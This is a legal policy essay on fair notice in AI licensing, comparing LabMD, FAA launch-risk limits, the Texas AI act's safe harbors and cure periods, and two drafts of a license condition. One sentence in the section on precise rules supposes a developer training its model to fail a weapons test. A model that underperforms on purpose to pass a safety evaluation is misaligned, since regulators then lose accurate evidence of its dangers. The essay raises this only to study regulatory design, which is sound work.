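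The notice problem is most serious for the duty to report. The bill would require Homeland Security to issue a rule making companies report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. A company would have to decide, without any order, whether its model had pursued an unintended goal. It might send thousands of trivial reports if it reported every such case, but using its own judgment might lead it to omit one that the agency considered serious. The rule could fix much of this problem by giving examples and setting a minimum level of harm. The bill also excuses trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

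A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider it. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied. The company could also go straight to the D.C. Circuit, much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill does not require the department to give the company its reasons or explain what would end the order, so the company might reach the court before it knew what it had to disprove. Congress would get a report describing the determination behind the order, and the simplest improvement would be to send the company the same explanation when the order takes effect.

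## Writing a license condition that gives fair notice

An agency's order to one company can be as vague as a statute. The FTC issued such an order to LabMD, a laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer, in the dispute that led to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). In 2005, against company policy, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, which let strangers download files from one of her folders. For about ten months in 2007 and 2008, that folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people.

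Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD removed LimeWire but refused the services, and Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file. The FTC accused LabMD of an unfair practice and listed its general failings, such as poor staff training and outdated software. An administrative law judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury. In 2016 the commissioners overruled the judge and ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least twenty years, although LabMD had already stopped operating.

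The appeals court assumed that LabMD's carelessness was unlawful and ruled only on the order. It imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD's program lacked some security measure. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need the measure, an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees, and nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them. If the judge requires the measure anyway, the FTC can keep coming back for more, until the judge and the agency are managing the company together. LabMD could have owed up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. The court wrote that penalties under such an imprecise order might deny due process, and threw out the order.

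That reasoning goes too far if it applies to every legal standard. Juries in negligence cases often choose between experts on reasonable care, and the government won the SeaWorld case under an equally broad duty. The decision is more convincing as a ruling about orders to a single company. The FTC had investigated LabMD for years and knew how the file had leaked. The judges suggested that the FTC could have enforced an order to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

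### Conditions in one developer's license

A condition in one developer's license is much like the FTC's order. Before issuing the license, the agency will have read the application and probably tested the model, so it can name the safeguard it cares about. Suppose it grants a license because the developer's filter blocks most attempts to get help with pathogens. If the license requires only "reasonable safeguards against misuse", a later dispute could leave two experts disagreeing about what is reasonable, as in the court's example. The license could instead require the developer to run the filter on every conversation and to let through no more than 2 percent of the attacks in a named test.

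*LabMD* applies imperfectly to licensing. The court relied partly on the clear and convincing evidence standard for contempt, and a licensing statute would probably set a lower one. Other federal appeals courts do not have to follow the decision. The agency could also argue that the developer applied for the license and could have asked what the condition meant, so a developer offered an unclear condition should ask before accepting it.

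The law firm Ellis & Winters quotes the argument for the broad order, which was that it gave LabMD "the flexibility to tailor its compliance" as its business changed. The FTC gave up some of that flexibility after it lost. It still requires a general security program but now adds specific safeguards such as staff training, access controls and encryption, as Smith (2020), then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, explained in *New and improved FTC data security orders*. Inside Privacy's *FTC summarizes 2019 changes to data security orders* warned that the changes could place additional obligations on companies and their senior leaders. TeachPrivacy called the court's opinion narrow but thought it encouraged the micromanagement that the judges wanted to avoid.

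If a license named one filter and the AI developer later built a better one, the developer would have good reason to complain. The license could prevent this by allowing any substitute that does at least as well on the same test.

### A number borrowed from rocket launches

Congress may soon have to choose wording that applies to the whole industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

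The most obvious way to make a condition precise is to define the harm and state how much risk of it the law allows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both when it licenses commercial space launches. Under the federal regulation *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, a company may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is no more than 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. The risk to any single member of the public may not exceed one in a million.

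To find the expected number, a company takes each possible accident and multiplies its probability by the average number of casualties it would cause:

expected casualties = sum of (probability of each accident × average casualties if it happens)

Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking up where the debris would injure 0.03 people on average, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a toxic cloud that would injure 0.2 people on average. The expected number of injuries is 0.00006 from the debris and 0.00002 from the cloud, for a total of 0.00008, so the company may launch. If twice as many people lived under the flight path, the debris alone would contribute 0.00012 and the launch would be illegal.

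A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 casualties produce the same expected number of casualties, so an average doesn't show how severe an accident could be. The FAA therefore has a separate requirement for accidents with severe consequences. A company can meet it by, for example, being able to abort a flight that goes wrong.

Even this license has open-ended parts. The numerical limits cover debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects, and the FAA decides about any other hazard case by case. It can also set stricter limits to protect critical assets when national interests require it. A company's risk analysis must be "statistically valid" and at least as cautious as the results of earlier accidents and tests, so the FAA can dispute the company's calculations even when the limit itself is not in dispute. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also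 leaves some room for different methods in its sections on means of compliance and on showing an "equivalent level of safety".

The launch limit's number would not transfer well to AI. Recent AI laws treat an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than about 50 people. Under the launch limit, a model that could cause one such incident would pass only if the probability was below 0.0001 ÷ 50, or 1 in 500,000. Launch companies can defend estimates that small with records of rocket failures, debris calculations, and population maps, but AI developers cannot. An AI agency would do better to copy the rule's structure but set the limit on something it can count, such as the share of weapons-related tasks a model solves, even though that is only a rough guide to danger.

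### Examples and advance rulings

Examples take less work to write than thresholds, and they help most when they describe borderline cases. Developers would learn nothing from an obvious case, such as a model that designs a working bomb for anyone who asks. An agency could instead describe a model that reliably helps with a failed chemical synthesis, and explain that it would license the model to run on the developer's own servers behind a tested filter but would not let the developer publish the weights. Developers would then know that the decision depends on whether anyone can remove the filter.

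Developers may mistake a few examples for a complete list. The FCC avoided this problem in the location data case by saying that its examples were not exhaustive, but such a statement also makes examples less reassuring. A new agency would have to invent most of its examples because it would have decided few cases.

In an advance ruling, an agency answers one developer's question about the developer's own plans. The launch regulations provide for incremental review, and an AI agency could similarly approve a test plan before training and the safeguards before release.

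Advance rulings take up expert staff time, and the agency has to commit before it sees the finished model. It should therefore limit each ruling to the facts the developer gave it, so that an unexpected ability reopens the question. It also needs to publish a summary of each ruling, or developers that ask questions will know more about the standard than those that don't. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has a weaker version of advance rulings. A company that believes in good faith that it complied may ask for an expedited hearing or a declaratory judgment, but only after the attorney general has sued it.

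### Safe harbors and cure periods

The Texas act also has a safe harbor. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through testing, feedback, or state agency guidelines. It is also not liable if it finds the violation through an internal review while it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of a NIST risk framework, or with another recognized framework.

This gives companies a reason to look for problems, but it does not make the law much clearer, because lawyers can still argue about what counts as substantial compliance or a recognized framework. A company that followed last year's version of a NIST framework could also lose its protection the day NIST published a new one. A licensing agency could name a specific edition and give developers several months to adopt the next.

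A more serious drawback is that a developer may follow every listed step and still release a dangerous model. The safe harbor should therefore protect the developer from a fine but not from an order to fix or withdraw the model.

A cure period lets a company correct a violation before it pays anything. In Texas, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids the suit if it fixes the problem, documents how, and changes its policies to prevent it from happening again. The 15 days that ATF allows holders of explosives licenses would be too short for a developer that had to retrain and retest a model.

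The Texas letter has to identify the legal provisions at issue but doesn't have to state the facts. A licensing statute should require the letter to describe what the model did and what result would satisfy the agency.

Cure periods also let a developer avoid a fine for its first violation, and a dangerous model may stay online while the developer works on it. Texas partly addresses this by setting higher penalties for violations that a company cannot cure, $80,000 to $200,000 each compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for curable ones. But the act leaves it to a court to decide which violations are curable, so a company may not learn which range applies until the end of its case. An AI statute could specify the main example of an incurable violation, which is publishing the weights of a model that fails the test. It could also let the agency restrict access to a model immediately and delay only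 the fine.

### Knowing violations and published promises

Many of the Texas act's bans apply only to people who mean to do harm. One forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Such a ban raises few notice problems, but it would be nearly useless as a safety license condition, because hardly any developer wants its model to help terrorists and the license exists to stop careless companies.

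A knowledge requirement is a better fit. Under the FTC Act, a company that breaks one of the agency's rules on unfair practices owes a civil penalty only if it knew that the practice was unfair and prohibited, or if the circumstances fairly implied that it knew. A developer with a similar defense could argue that it didn't know the agency considered its test results unreasonable. Because circumstances can imply knowledge, a company can't protect itself by refusing to read the rules. The drawback is that the agency has to prove actual or implied knowledge, which takes longer and sometimes fails.

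The FTC Act also lets the agency seek penalties from a company that actually knew the FTC had ordered another company to stop the same practice. The company may still argue that the earlier decision was wrong. A similar rule would suit AI licensing because there are so few frontier developers that an agency could send each final decision to all of them, and none could later claim not to have known about the problem.

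A statute can also require a developer to follow its own published safety framework, as California's SB 53 and New York's new AI article do. This mostly avoids notice problems, but it gives companies a reason to promise little, or only "appropriate safeguards", which would be no easier to enforce than the order in *LabMD*. It also exposes a company with strict commitments to more fines than a rival with weak ones. An agency could reduce both problems by setting a minimum for every framework and approving the text before it grants a license. Approval would take time, and the agency would still need to define the minimum.

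### What precise rules miss

Opponents of precise rules have strong historical evidence. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s, which defined them by how many millions of operations they could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

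The same paper cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. For example, a developer might train its model to fail a weapons test. A fixed limit also gives a developer no reason to make a model safer once the model meets it.

A list of known dangers may also omit the one that turns out to matter. The paper points to the Toxic Substances Control Act as a way to handle unknown risks. EPA keeps a list of chemicals already made in the United States, and a company needs permission before it manufactures a chemical that is not on the list. An AI law could similarly require a broader review of any model with an ability that no licensed model has shown. This trigger would be somewhat clearer than "unreasonable risk", but someone would still have to decide what counts as a new ability.

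Agencies can update precise rules, but slowly. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a first White House review of a significant rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a second review. Together these steps could take up to 240 days, not including the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments, and complex rules may need a longer comment period. If the agency wants new information from developers, approval of its forms can take up to 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process. A narrower exemption might cover changes to test tasks and computing budgets but keep public comment for the pass mark, because setting it means deciding how much danger the public should accept.

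Some numerical limits last much longer than others. The FAA's launch limit was already 0.0001 expected casualties in an earlier rule, LegalFix's *Section 417.107*. In 2016 the FAA adopted a single casualty figure that adds up three hazards, and gave launch and reentry separate risk budgets. It later combined several sets of regulations in *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements*, a rule meant to increase flexibility, and the current text still has the 0.0001 limit. The launch limit measures injuries to people, which matter just as much when rockets improve, whereas the supercomputer limit measured the technology itself. A statute could therefore set a numerical limit on harm and leave the test score to regulations that the agency can revise. After *Loper Bright*, the statute should also expressly authorize the agency to define "unreasonable risk".

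### Broad refusals and specific fines

Drafters can let an agency refuse permission under a broad standard but allow fines only for violating a specific rule. The agency could then stop a model because of a danger nobody had listed, but it could fine a developer only for breaking a requirement the developer could have read. The law supports this split because a fine is always a sanction, while a refusal on the merits usually is not.

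The FTC Act already works roughly this way. Congress left its ban on unfair practices extremely broad because it thought a complete list of them was impossible. When the FTC proves a violation in its own proceedings, it orders the company to stop. A civil penalty requires something more specific, such as a violation of that order or a knowing violation of a rule that defines the practice "with specificity". The FTC lost in *LabMD* because its order was about as broad as the statute.

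A developer could object that refusal may hurt it more than a fine, because a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model would pay $10 million to release it. The split does not help that company, and it still lets officials favor a competitor. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and test results, and to state its concerns before the main training run.

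A safety advocate might worry instead about a model that passes every specific rule and then turns out to be dangerous. The agency could order the developer to withdraw the model and fine it for disobeying, but could not fine it for the release. That limit is acceptable if the developer could not have foreseen the danger. To deter developers from hiding a danger they discover, the statute could add a penalty for knowingly failing to report a serious new ability.

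The Senate draft that Stan described would lose much of the advantage of this split if it imposed heavy fines for violating its duty of care but set no specific rules.

### Two drafts of one condition

Suppose Congress requires a federal license to release advanced AI models and expressly lets the licensing agency define the conditions. The agency's first draft is a single sentence: "A developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm."

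Draft two keeps that sentence and adds four provisions, which the agency adopts after public comment:

- **Method:** The agency tests each model on 400 secret tasks that match a published description. The model gets five attempts at each task, and one success is enough. The agency publishes the tools, the computing budget and the grading rules.
- **Threshold:** A model poses an unreasonable risk if it solves more than 20 percent of the tasks, with no allowance for sampling error.
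- **Cure:** Before it imposes a fine or revokes a license, the agency must describe the problem in writing and give the developer 60 days to fix it. If the developer does not, a daily fine can run from the date of release.
- **Changes:** A new method or threshold takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to earlier conduct.

The table shows how each draft would probably fare in court.

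| Event | Draft one | Draft two |
|---|---|---|
| The agency refuses a license before it has issued any guidance | The refusal survives a notice challenge | The refusal stands if the model is over the threshold, and is doubtful if it is under |
| The agency fines a developer after a written warning | The fine stands only for conduct after a specific warning | The whole fine stands |
| The agency revokes a license after the test changes | The developer wins if the revocation rests on the new test | The revocation stands once the notice and cure periods have passed |

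### A refusal before any guidance

Suppose the agency refuses the first license application under draft one because the model gives too much help with nerve agents. The developer could not have predicted that result, but it would probably lose a fair notice claim because the agency considered the whole application and judged what the model might do in future, without punishing anyone. The Fifth Circuit's decision against the e-cigarette company VDX supports the agency, although draft one, unlike the e-cigarette law, also uses its vague phrase to define what developers may not do. The developer would have a better chance if it challenged the agency's reasons. A court might send the decision back as arbitrary if the refusal letter gave no test results and did not explain why the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

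Under draft two, the agency has issued no guidance beyond the condition, but the condition contains a number. If the model solves 27 percent of the tasks, the refusal is easy to defend.

Suppose the model solves 15 percent but officials find it can take over industrial control systems, which the tasks do not cover. The agency would argue that draft two makes a high score one kind of unreasonable risk and does not rule out others. The developer would answer that everyone reads a threshold as a pass mark, so a model under the limit has earned its license. The word "if" in the threshold supports the agency, but a court could go either way. Draft two is therefore worse than draft one at stopping a new danger. One more sentence would fix this: "A score of 20 percent or less protects a developer from fines but does not entitle it to a license."

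### A fine after a written warning

A developer adds a feature that lets its licensed model plan laboratory work, and releases the updated model on March 1. On April 1 the agency writes that the model solves 31 percent of the agency's tasks, that the agency considers anything over 20 percent unreasonable, and that the developer has until May 31 to lower the score. The developer does nothing, and on June 30 the agency seeks a fine of $100,000 for each day.

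Under draft one, the agency could probably collect for the 30 days in June, or $3 million, because the letter warned the developer directly, and the court in General Electric's case recognized a direct warning as a substitute for a clear rule. The fine for March, April and May would probably fail, because nobody could have worked out the 20 percent limit from the words "unreasonable risk". The agency might still recover for those months if it could show that the developer had ignored an obvious danger, such as serious misuse that the developer's own staff had reported. If the letter had warned only of "unreasonable risk", the developer could use *LabMD* to contest the fine for June as well.

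Under draft two, the agency could collect fines for all 122 days from March 1 to June 30, a total of $12.2 million. The threshold and method were public before the release, so the developer could have written its own tasks from the published description and found the problem. The letter gave the developer a chance to avoid the fine but was not the only source of notice. If the developer had added a filter and reduced the score to 18 percent by May 31, it would have owed nothing.

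### A revocation after the test changes

Another developer gets a license for a model that solves 15 percent of the tasks. The agency later learns that attackers keep trying much longer than it had assumed, so it increases the number of attempts from five to ten. The same model now solves 24 percent, and the agency revokes the license.

Under draft one, the agency has never published either test. A court would probably set the revocation aside because, as in the Chrysler seat belt case, the developer failed a test whose conditions it could not have known. The agency would do better to rely on present danger than on a failed test. It could show that people had used the model in attacks. It would normally have to describe those facts in writing and give the developer a chance to respond, as section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires. Draft one's vagueness would help the agency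 here because it never committed itself to a test. It would therefore not have changed its position under *Wages* and would have little to explain about the old test.

Under draft two, the agency publishes the ten-attempt test and explains why it is replacing the old one. It also has to consider the hospitals and other customers that rely on the model. The developer has 90 days before the new test takes effect, and then 60 days after a written notice to add a safeguard, such as a limit on repeated attempts. If the model still solves more than 20 percent, the revocation should stand, because the agency would be judging only the developer's continued service under a test announced in advance. Draft two and the *Fox* decision both bar the agency from fining the developer for the original release.

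If the agency revoked the license the day after it published the new test, it would lose in court for breaking its own rule. Under draft two, a model that fails the new test can therefore stay on the market for at least 150 days, which is a long time if attackers are already using the model. Draft two should include a separate power to suspend a model in an emergency, with a written explanation and a quick hearing, and keep the slower timetable for revocation and fines.
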